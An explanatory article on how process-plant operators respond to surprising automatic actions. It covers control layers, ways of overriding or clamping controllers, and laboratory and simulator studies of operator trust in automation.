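# How industrial operators respond when automation acts unexpectedly: override, trust and switching off

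## Automatic actions in plants and grids, and what operators can do about them

Refineries, chemical works, nuclear plants and power grids run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and voltages, and computers compare the readings with targets and operate valves, pumps and circuit breakers. Operators in a control room choose the targets, watch for trouble and can intervene in most automatic actions.

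Psychologists, control engineers and accident investigators have studied how operators use that power since at least the early 1970s. Much of this work focuses on what operators do when the automation does something abnormal or surprising. They may leave it on, reverse its action, narrow its limits or switch it off. A stated reason for the automation's action may or may not change that choice. Most of the evidence concerns conventional controllers, which follow equations that engineers fixed in advance. Studies of AI in working control rooms are few and recent.

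### The layers of automation on a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. A steam heater at the bottom, called the reboiler, boils the liquid. The vapour rises to a condenser at the top and turns back into liquid, part of which flows back down the column as reflux. Increasing the steam flow heats the bottom of the column, and increasing the reflux cools the top.

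The lowest layer of automation is the control loop. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists its three parts: an instrument that measures one quantity, a controller that compares the measurement with a target called the setpoint, and an actuator, often a valve, that carries out the correction. The primer estimates that 5 billion loops worldwide run the commonest control rule, known as PID. A version without the derivative term (the D) calculates the valve position u as

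u = b + K (e + (1/T) ∫ e dt)

where e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, b the valve's normal position, K the strength of the response and T a time constant. The integral grows for as long as a gap remains, so the valve keeps moving until the measurement is back on target.

*OperAItor* (2026) studies software agents that run a simulated chemical process through faults. The column in the simulation has conventional control loops. One holds the top temperature by adjusting reflux, another holds the bottom temperature by adjusting steam, and a third holds the pressure by adjusting the condenser's cooling water. When the simulated cooling water warmed by 3 K, the pressure deviated by no more than 0.011 bar because the cooling-water valve opened from about 60% to 69%. Nobody approved that movement, and an operator who watched only the pressure would have seen almost no change. The simulated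 loops recalculate once a minute, but in a real plant such loops act within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023).

Above the loops, many refineries and petrochemical plants run model predictive control, or MPC, which uses a model of the process to plan many adjustments at once within set limits. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, gives the usual recipe. Written for a single quantity, the controller looks for the moves that minimise

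Σ [ Q (y − s)² + R (Δu)² ]

over a stretch of future time steps. Here y is the predicted value, s its setpoint and Δu the size of each move, while the weights Q and R let engineers trade accuracy against abrupt movement. The controller carries out the first planned move, measures again and recalculates. Its moves are mostly new setpoints for the loops below.

The control engineer Howard Boder points out in *Switching off* that a computer can adjust a process every minute, day and night. The profit comes from running close to the limits. A driver on cruise control can hold 69 mph on a 70 mph motorway, and model predictive control (MPC) that holds a column steady can run it closer to the limits of the equipment or the product specification. MPC may also cut the steam because of a forecast, before any reading on the operator's screen has changed. Both actions can look wrong to an operator used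 to a comfortable margin.

Each layer sets targets for the one below and must give it time to reach them. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that a layer should respond four to ten times more slowly than the layer beneath it. A simple loop covers 63% of the distance to a new target after one time constant and 98% after four, so a layer above that acted much sooner would change the target before the loop had settled. Economic optimisation, where present, revises production targets every few hours or days. Many plants leave these upper decisions to people. Skogestad's lecture slides, *Supervisory control*, list the operator and model predictive control (MPC) as alternatives for the same level of the hierarchy. An operator who switches MPC off therefore takes over its work, while the loops underneath keep running.

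An alarm has no effect on a process unless an operator acts on it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator, describes an alarm that protects against a major accident as a chain made up of a sensor, an annunciator, a response by the operator "(not automated)", and the equipment the operator then uses. If a plant credits that chain with cutting the risk by more than a factor of ten, the whole chain, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system.

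The protection system trips, isolates or starts equipment when a safety limit is crossed, without waiting for anyone to act. On the column, it might shut off the steam when pressure is high. In the simulated chemical plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the interlocks (automatic safety cut-outs) halt everything once the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, whatever the other layers are doing.

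Power grids have comparable layers. Generators adjust their output within seconds to hold the frequency, control-centre software sends them new targets, and protective relays disconnect a faulted line in a fraction of a second. If the frequency keeps falling, relays also disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called automatic load shedding. Operators can also order load shedding manually.

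### When an action becomes a surprise

Operators expect most automatic actions. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. The idea comes from research on airliner cockpits. Woods and Sarter took the term from a 1997 work they wrote with Charles Billings. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), they apply it to flight crews surprised by what the autoflight system does or fails to do. They illustrate the experience with pilots' questions: "What is it doing now?" "Why did it do this?" "How did I get into this mode?"

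When a pilot makes a wrong entry or the system changes mode by its own logic, the crew's expectations of the aircraft become wrong before anyone notices. Woods and Sarter found that crews seldom learned this from their displays and usually discovered it when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there might be little room to recover. The risk was greatest where automation acted without an immediate instruction, users did not fully understand it, and it gave weak feedback about its present and future behaviour.

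An MPC meets the first of those conditions by design. Whether it meets the others depends on training and displays, and Boder has met operators who started a shift without ever having seen the controller. The parallel is limited because a crew cannot stop an aircraft in the air, whereas an operator can often shut a column down, though doing so costs money.

Researchers disagree about what causes automation surprises. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names two main causes, a poor mental model and poor information about the automation's state, and argues that they need different remedies. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes a deeper split between research that compares an individual's thinking with a norm and research that studies how people and machines together make sense of a situation. Woods and Sarter lean towards the second approach.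 They treat a surprise as a breakdown in coordination and reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as diagnoses. On either view, a surprise alone doesn't prove that the automation has malfunctioned. The MPC may have cut the steam to keep the process within a limit that the operator had overlooked, or its model may have gone out of date.

### Six ways to respond

An operator who sees the MPC cut the column's steam for no apparent reason has six broad options. They differ in how easily someone can undo them and in what the next shift can see of them.

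| Response | At the column | Undoing it | What the next shift sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The operator lets the steam fall | Nothing to undo, and every other option stays open for a while | Ordinary trends |
| Investigate | The operator compares the MPC's prediction with the measured temperature, or phones the control engineer | Nothing to undo, but time passes | Only what the operator writes down |
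| Override | The operator takes the steam out of the MPC's hands and raises it again | One entry at the console; the column then needs time to follow | A changed value, with the rest of the controller on |
| Clamp | The operator sets the upper and lower limits on steam almost together | Easy, if anyone remembers the old limits | A controller that appears to be on |
| Switch off | The operator puts the whole MPC in manual | One command, once the operator is willing | A controller plainly in manual |
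| Bypass | The operator disables the high-pressure trip while the column runs | Restoring the trip is quick; an accident in the meantime is permanent | An indicator, if the plant has fitted one |

Clamping is the hardest of these to spot. Boder visited an oil refinery where a large optimisation scheme had been idle for quite a while. It covered a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and the distillation units after it. The operators had gradually narrowed the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had no freedom left. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. This is one engineer's experience, but it fits the way clamping develops: a tight limit that made sense one night stays in place because nothing prompts anyone to widen it.

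Most plants let operators change these limits freely. A few lock them, so that operators can adjust only the essential ones or turn the controller off. Boder sees a case for locking them, since engineers have to deal with the underlying problem when a controller is in manual. But locking also gives good operators less room to use their judgement.

Operators tend to turn off an entire controller and do not always isolate the part that misbehaves, so in Boder's experience they switch off large controllers needlessly more often than small ones. They may also switch off automation for reasons that have little to do with any particular action it takes. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

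Bypasses carry the highest stakes, and plants have many rules for them. According to the consultancy Kenexis, IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires a time limit and compensating measures for a bypass. The trade site Instrumentation Tools says that a bypass switch needs a key lock or password, and that the control room should show when the safety system is out of action.

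Managers knew that operators were bypassing an interlock at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in West Virginia, but this did not prevent an explosion there in 2008. During a start-up, operators fed highly reactive methomyl into a treatment vessel without first filling it with solvent, and the vessel exploded. The interlock should have stopped them, but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that it had been bypassed, as on earlier occasions. The CSB's chairman told Congress that the habit arose because a heater was too small, which managers had long known, and this led operators to depart from the written procedure.

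Operators can bypass alarms too. In *Human Factors*, Campbell reports a supervisor's account of an amino acid plant where operators had so many alarms that they turned them all off and watched more than a dozen screens instead.

### Approval, veto and review

Which of these responses are available to an operator depends on when the operator becomes involved. People use "human in the loop" for three different arrangements. In the first, the operator approves each action beforehand. For example, an optimiser may propose a new temperature for the column and wait until the operator accepts it. In the second, the operator supervises and can veto, as with an MPC that acts every minute while the operator watches and can stop it. In the third, the automation acts first and people examine the action afterwards, as with a trip.

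Writing on AI often uses "human in the loop" loosely. Wagner and Kuebler (2025) want research on the human in the loop to move past simplistic "human approval" models. Verfassungsblog (2025) applies the phrase to European rules on online content under which a person looks at a case only after an algorithm has decided it. The European Data Protection Supervisor defines human oversight as active involvement in monitoring, which is closest to the veto. Readers therefore cannot tell from a sentence such as "a human remains in the loop" whether anyone could have prevented the action.

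The choice between manual and automatic shutdown depends largely on how fast a failure develops. Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown when the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. When a failure develops within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the process should not be built.

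Requiring operators to approve automatic actions adds to their work even when they have time for it. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and had to check the computer as well. A veto is weak for a different reason, since operators cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen when it weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

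### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's five-page paper in a control-engineering journal is still the starting point for *The ironies of human factors* (2025). She wrote that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These are mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

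Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched an automatic plant for years may control it like a novice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

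An operator who steps in suddenly also knows little about the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Without that preparation, an operator must either act on very little information or spend time catching up.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Control loops can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In the *OperAItor* column, the pressure stayed constant because the valve opened as the cooling deteriorated. Had the cooling continued to deteriorate, the pressure would have held until the valve was fully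 open.

She suggests that operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. The most successful automation, in which operators seldom have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, some of them from aviation, and it does not measure how much skill a plant operator loses or how fast. It cites Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, so automation seemed to help most under high workload. It also cites Sinaiko, who reported in 1972 that the men in his studies accepted the computer's decisions when loads were light and overrode them much more often when loads were heavy. The tasks differed, so the results do not contradict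 each other, but they suggest that people may reject help when it would be most useful.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Sinaiko described what people did, not what they believed. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, makes a similar distinction between reliance and trust. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the work to the automation. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but leave it on because the workload is too high to do anything else. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what operators did.

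The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people miss its failures. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. They also used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without regard for the people who must work with it.

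Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers.

Parasuraman and Riley argue that false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a dangerous state is present at one check in a thousand, and a detector never misses it but gives a false alarm at 1% of the other checks. The detector will produce about ten false alarms for every true one, so an operator who learns to ignore it is responding to real experience that most of its alarms are false.

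Whether an intervention counts as disuse depends on whether the automation was right, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Operator leaves the automation alone | Operator intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation is right** | Appropriate reliance: the MPC cuts the steam and the column stays within its limits | Disuse: the operator restores the steam and pushes the column towards a trip |
| **Automation is wrong** | Misuse: the MPC follows an outdated model and the product goes off specification | Appropriate intervention: the operator takes over and keeps the product on specification |

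Plant records usually show whether operators used the automation (the column of this table) but seldom whether it would have worked (the row). A log may show that a controller was in manual for a month, but that is disuse only if the controller would have done the job. Boder lists many good reasons to switch a controller off, including a missing constraint, a model that has drifted, and a shift that was never trained.

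Clamping is also hard to assign to a column, because the controller is on but can hardly act. Lee and See concede that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification, since it is often a matter of degree. An operator can also be right to step in but then control the process badly, as Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator might. To place an event in the table, someone has to work out what the automation would have done next if nobody had intervened.

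## Models of operator trust and their laboratory tests

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used simulated plants to study why people take over from automation and why they hand control back. Participants run the plant, choose between automatic and manual control, and rate their trust in the automation as faults appear and disappear. Because the experimenters introduce the faults, they know whether the automation would have coped on its own.

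### Muir's model of trust

Muir, whose doctoral research in Neville Moray's group at Toronto began this line of experiments, based her model on research on trust between people. Rempel and colleagues had proposed in 1985 that trust between partners rests at first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, explains how Muir applied these ideas to machines. A machine is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation, and dependable if a person can rely on it as a whole. Faith is the expectation that the machine will also perform in situations for which the person has no evidence yet.

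An operator new to the distillation column could judge the predictability of its model predictive control (MPC) within a few shifts, by noticing whether it cuts the steam whenever the bottom temperature climbs. Dependability takes longer to judge, because it concerns the whole controller in good conditions and bad. Faith would mean trusting the controller with a feedstock that the column has never run. Muir expected operators to go through these stages in the same order as partners do. On her account, a surprising action most harms the trust of a newcomer, who has only the controller's consistency to go on, while an operator with years of good experience may trust it almost as much as before.

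Muir also asked what people mean when they say they trust a machine. She drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber, who distinguished expecting someone to be technically competent from expecting them to put their duty to others before their own interests. Muir predicted that competence would matter more for machines, and her experiments supported this prediction.

### Matching trust to capability

High trust doesn't help an operator whose automatic controller performs poorly, so Lee and See ask how well trust matches what the automation can do, using calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches the automation's capability. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or time, or to the system as a whole.

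Suppose the MPC holds the column within its limits on 95% of summer shifts but only 65% of winter ones, because its model fits warm weather. An operator who expects it to succeed 80% of the time all year is right on average, but that trust has no resolution. It will be too low in July and too high in January. Another operator knows that the steam model is out of date and distrusts the reflux and pressure moves as well. That operator's trust lacks functional specificity, and the operator will probably switch off the whole controller when removing only the steam from its control would have been enough.

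Operators can base their trust in automation on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to Muir's predictability, dependability and faith. Two operators may give the same trust rating for different reasons, and those reasons matter when the automation acts unexpectedly. An operator who knows only its track record has just seen that record broken, while one who knows how the controller works can consider whether the action makes sense.

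Lee and See base their distinction between trust and reliance on a model by the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments used a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. In Jieun Lee's description, raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a steam heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Colder milk returns to the start, and hotter milk, which has burned, goes to waste. The participant tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible and can set the pump's flow by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

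Muir ran her experiments first, but Lee and Moray published first, in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes their design. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which could be run automatically or by hand. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. A pump failed to respond accurately at trial 26 and again at trial 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that one fault lasted for a single trial and the other for a whole day's trials.

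Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed. Both kinds of fault lowered the ratings for several trials. Trust began to recover while the lasting fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level.

The ratings may be flawed, because the instructions told participants that they would be assessing the plant's performance and listed trust as one of the criteria. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this led people to base their trust on the plant's results, whatever had caused them.

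### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series equation to the ratings. With its terms grouped, it reads

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ [Performance(t) + φ₂ Performance(t−1)] + A₂ [Fault(t) + φ₃ Fault(t−1)] + a(t)

where t is the present trial and t−1 the one before. Performance is the plant's output, Fault is the pump fault and a(t) is random variation. The coefficient φ₁ gives the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. A₁ and A₂ give the immediate effects of output and faults (A₂ is negative), and φ₂ and φ₃ let the previous trial's output and fault have an effect of their own.

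An example with invented numbers shows how the equation behaves. Suppose trust has settled at 8 out of 10, φ₁ is 0.6 and φ₃ is zero. Steady output adds 3.2 points in every trial, and a fault takes off 3 points in the trial in which it occurs.

| Trial | Pump | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Works | 0.6 × 8.00 + 3.2 | 8.00 |
| 26 | Fails | 0.6 × 8.00 + 3.2 − 3 | 5.00 |
| 27 | Works | 0.6 × 5.00 + 3.2 | 6.20 |
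| 28 | Works | 0.6 × 6.20 + 3.2 | 6.92 |
| 29 | Works | 0.6 × 6.92 + 3.2 | 7.35 |
| 30 | Works | 0.6 × 7.35 + 3.2 | 7.61 |

After a fault, trust drops in one step, then recovers gradually, with each step closing 40% of the remaining gap. The equation includes only the present trial and the one before, but the fault still affects trust four trials later because trust carries over from one trial to the next. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for Europe's air traffic organisation, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) draw the practical lesson that people start each session with a certain level of trust, which only their one or two latest experiences then change.

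With these numbers, a fault that never cleared would reduce trust almost to zero. The participants' trust did not follow this pattern, and the full equation allows for two possible reasons. Output may recover as people learn to work round the fault, which raises the performance term. Or φ₃ may be strongly negative, so that a fault already present in the previous trial reduces trust less than a new one.

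The equation has a weakness when applied to operators who take over, because it treats good output as raising trust even when the participant produced that output by hand. An operator who has put a controller in manual sees no further evidence about it, so it isn't obvious why trust should recover.

Later experiments suggest other changes. Yang and colleagues had 75 adults pick out pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials. The aid's mistakes lowered trust by more than its correct answers raised it. Mistakes lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and correct answers raised it more when the participant had answered wrongly without the aid. Recognising pictures is very different from running a column, but if the same holds in a control room, an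 operator who catches an MPC's error in time will lose less trust in it than one whose column trips after the same error.

Yang's group also reports that an average person's trust stabilizes with repeated use of the same automation. Lee and Moray's equation cannot reproduce this with fixed coefficients, because a fault of a given size then lowers trust by the same number of points at trial 5 as at trial 500.

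The idea that trust depends on past experience has fairly good support. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid alongside software agents, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they had found. Among participants whose agents varied in ability from trial to trial, a time-series model predicted trust better than an ordinary regression did.

### Trust against self-confidence

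Operators who give automation a low trust rating may still leave it on, because manual control might be worse. Lee and Moray suggested in 1992 that people compare their trust in the controller with their confidence in their own ability to do its job, and prefer automatic control when their trust is higher and manual control when it is lower.

In the example above, a participant whose self-confidence stays at 6.5 would prefer manual control after trials 26 and 27 and return to automatic after trial 28. A participant with a self-confidence of 4.5 would never leave automatic, even though both lost the same amount of trust.

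John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested the idea in further experiments on the pasteurisation plant. He and Moray developed the work in a 1994 paper. A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave the same pattern. The biases also matched the participants' general attitudes to automation.

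These figures are high for a model of human behaviour, but trust and self-confidence do not account for all of the fit. The model also included a separate bias for each person and could draw on that person's habits in earlier trials. A participant who used the automatic pump in the last trial will probably use it in the next, so a model can fit well by relying on past behaviour while explaining little about when someone takes over.

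Kelly and colleagues conclude from this research that faults in the system reduce operators' trust in it, whereas operators' own accidents reduce their self-confidence. A bad manual intervention may therefore make an operator rely more on a controller that has not improved. The out-of-practice operator Bainbridge describes can lose skill without noticing. If that operator's self-confidence stays high, weighing it against trust in the automation will favour manual control just when the automation would do better.

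Lewandowsky and colleagues repeated the comparison but let participants hand part of a simulated process either to automation or to another operator. Faults in the automation reduced both trust and self-confidence, and fault-free running restored them. The researchers argued that the abrupt loss of trust is sensible in a plant, where an operator who waits for more evidence may lose the chance to act.

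### Small errors and the spread of distrust

Muir's own experiments bear most directly on surprises. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two of them. One used six male engineering students and a pump that could deliver a different flow from the one requested (a control error) or deliver the right flow but display the wrong number. Each error could be absent, constant or variable, giving nine combinations. When Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant, a constant error made the value 10% too high, and a variable control error scattered the flow around its target with a standard deviation of 2%.

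Trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, even when the error did not affect the plant's overall performance. Variable errors reduced trust more than constant ones, which an operator can work around by requesting slightly less. Operators can therefore lose trust in a controller while output stays the same, and a manager who looks only at output will not see why.

Muir and Moray also examined how far distrust spreads, which matters for a controller with dozens of functions. When the pump's display was wrong, participants also lost trust in its control, which was working properly. Their distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant, or to other plants. Participants' trust had some of the specificity that Lee and See recommend, but they distrusted the whole pump rather than only its faulty display.

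If operators regard an MPC as one component, a single bad temperature reading could lower their trust in every move it makes. This might help explain why Boder has seen operators turn off large controllers when only one part misbehaved. Nobody in these experiments ran an MPC, though, and operators who have worked with one for years may mentally divide it into components differently.

Participants used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. They watched the automation more closely when their trust was low, and John Lee also found that people checked distrusted controllers more often. An operator who trusts a controller thus gathers less evidence about whether the trust is still justified. Moray later argued that it is rational to check a reliable system less often, even though this can look like complacency. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss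 some faults, so a missed fault does not prove that the operator was careless.

The size of error needed to reduce trust is less certain. Kelly and colleagues contrast Muir's results with those of Moffa and Stokes, who found that medical staff doubted a decision aid only when its errors were large, perhaps because the staff deferred to an "expert" system. In another exception, air traffic controllers came to rely on a conflict alarm with known reliability problems, which the review attributes to their understanding its limits and seeing its benefits. A known weakness may reduce trust less than an unexpected one, and the students in the pasteurisation plant had to discover every weakness themselves.

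### A replication that came out differently

In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues rebuilt the plant and repeated the pump experiment. Twelve male students trained until they could keep the score above 80%, then ran the nine combinations of control and display error. Three let the vat run empty and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers the other nine. Jieun Lee's thesis gives the detailed results and adds a shorter experiment with engineering students, half of them women.

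| | Muir and Moray | Lee and colleagues | Jieun Lee's engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Average manual pump actions | 30.1 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Average score | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Best predictor of overall trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith after the last training session |

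The original result had already contradicted Muir's model, since faith came first and predictability last, the reverse of what she expected. Neither order appeared in the replication, where dependability was the best predictor of overall trust from the first use of the automatic pump to the end. FORRT's entry for *Trust in automation. Part II* in an online atlas of replications lists the outcome as "failed".

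That verdict is fair for the order of the stages, but the evidence for the order was never very strong. It comes from regressions with six people in one study and nine in the other, and the ratings of predictability, dependability and faith rise and fall together. The questions also overlap. One asked how far participants could count on the pump to do its job and another asked how far they trusted it, so we would expect the answers to agree.

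Lee and colleagues' students left the pump on automatic for more than five times as large a share of the time as Muir and Moray's. Jieun Lee favours the explanation that people in 2018 had grown up with automation and took to it more readily than people in the 1980s. But her own engineering students, who took part within about two years of Lee and colleagues' students and also in Japan, used the automatic pump for only 27% of the time. A change between generations can hardly explain that gap, so something else must affect these averages a great deal.

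The experiments also differed in that Muir and Moray paid a bonus, unlike the Japanese researchers. The rebuilt plant had a default flow of 20 litres a second, while a picture of the original showed 80, and Jieun Lee thinks the larger values may have made the plant easier to understand. Her students said in interviews that they found manual control difficult and expected the automatic pump to score better. Lee and Moray's comparison predicts this for people with little self-confidence, regardless of the decade.

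Individuals also behaved very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Of the nine people in the replication, three used only the automatic pump and three used only manual control. If two of the automatic users had preferred manual control, the average would have dropped from 64% to about 42%. Jieun Lee reports a very large test statistic for the difference from the 1996 study (t = 50.2, with 16 degrees of freedom), but the degrees of freedom suggest that she compared the averages of nine conditions in each study, not the individual people. The two studies had only 15 people in all, so the difference is much less certain than the statistic implies.

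Some of the 1996 findings were replicated more clearly than others. A display with a variable error again lowered trust, from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, and did so among the engineering students as well. Errors in the pump's control had no clear effect on overall trust in either group, and some people in the first group could not tell what kind of error they faced.

The link between trust and use weakened most. Muir and Moray found a high correlation between them, but in the replication it was 0.31, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in use. Among the engineering students it was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Comparing trust with self-confidence helped predict use only a little. The engineering students had the pump on automatic 31% of the time when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and 25% of the time when the reverse was true. These results suggest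 that a questionnaire may be a poor way to predict which operators will override a controller.

### Faults under four levels of automation

How much an operator loses by relying on automation depends partly on how well they can take over when it fails. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues measured this at Idaho National Laboratory in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015), using a simulated plant that heated water and mixed it with an invented chemical for two customers. Each participant had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. If any went too far out, the plant shut down and reset.

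The experiment compared four arrangements. Under manual control, the participant did everything. Under intermediate automation, the computer proposed a correction and waited for the participant to confirm or dismiss it. Adaptable automation let the participant hand over sections of the plant, but only if everything upstream was already automatic. Under full automation, the computer ran the plant while the participant watched and could take over any pump or valve. The researchers hoped that adaptable automation would combine the steady running of full automation with the quick reactions of manual control.

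Their first experiment, with 101 psychology students who had an hour each, found no difference between adaptable and intermediate automation. Many students lost control of the plant and never regained it. The second experiment used 16 employees of the laboratory, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the task and had to run the plant manually for ten minutes without a shutdown before continuing.

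Every 20-minute run then included two changes in a customer's order and two faults. In some faults the automation failed and the participant had to override it. In others a pump slowly lost flow with no explicit warning. The table gives the average number of seconds that something was out of range.

| | Minute before a change of order | Minute after production resumed | Minute after a fault | Shutdowns per 100 faults |
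|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 13 |

More automation gave better control in normal running and worse control after a fault. Adaptable automation showed the same trade-off. It came close to full automation in normal running but lost much of the protection against faults that less automation gave. The intermediate arrangement, in which the automation asked for approval, kept operators nearly as ready for a fault as manual control did, but they were almost as slow as under manual control to settle the plant after a new order.

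In an ordinary minute, the process was out of range for 5.7 seconds less under full automation than under manual control, but in the minute after a fault it was out of range for 10.9 seconds more. On this measure, full automation is worse overall only if faults occur in more than about one minute in three, which is far more often than in real plants. However, a shutdown can do far more harm than a few seconds of poor mixing, and someone who meets a fault once a year will probably react more slowly than participants who met one every ten minutes.

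Participants again differed widely. The best participant had the process out of range for 2 seconds in the minute after a fault, and the worst for 35. The worst performer also had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults, nearly half of all shutdowns that followed faults in the experiment. Everyone improved with practice. The average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, and may still have been falling.

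Le Blanc and colleagues partly blame a loss of awareness under automation for the poor response to faults, but their evidence is weak. When the simulation was frozen and participants were asked what had happened in the last three minutes, they scored 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under full automation. On a question about the current state of the plant, they scored lowest under manual control. It seems at least as likely that people under full automation knew roughly what was going on but needed longer to find the right pump, take it over and correct it.

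Participants rated the fully automatic plant the most variable of the four, although it stayed in range best. The researchers suggest that its control looked wrong to people who had been trained to set the pumps for a steady flow, because the automation kept starting and stopping the pumps and let concentrations swing within the permitted range. Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire after each run, but the report doesn't include the results, so we can't tell whether this unfamiliar way of running the plant reduced their trust in the automation.

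Students and laboratory staff in simulators also risk very little. A participant who distrusts the pump can try manual control out of curiosity, and does not have to answer to a shift manager if the milk burns. Jieun Lee suspects that this changes what trust depends on. She cites a study by Balfe and colleagues, in which predictability mattered to professional rail operators, and suggests that people responsible for a real railway cannot ignore small errors. Air traffic controllers may not think in terms of trust at all. Kelly and colleagues found some evidence that they ask only whether a tool works, and will not use it again once it has failed badly.

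The Idaho team wanted to repeat its comparison in a full-scale control-room simulator, with working nuclear operators as the participants. These operators have years of practice, written procedures and colleagues beside them, while almost none of the participants in these experiments had any of the three.

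## Simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews

A full-scope simulator connects a complete control room to a detailed computer model of a plant, including its controllers and protection systems. Researchers can use it to test licensed nuclear operators working with their usual colleagues and procedures. Much of this research comes from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has run experiments on automation since 1997.

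The HAMMLAB laboratory has three full-scope simulators, according to IFE, the energy research institute that runs it. They represent a pressurised water reactor, a Swedish boiling water reactor and an imagined plant with 12 small reactors. Professional crews run the simulated plants while researchers in a gallery introduce faults and rate how the crews cope.

### What a simulator reproduces and what a few crews can prove

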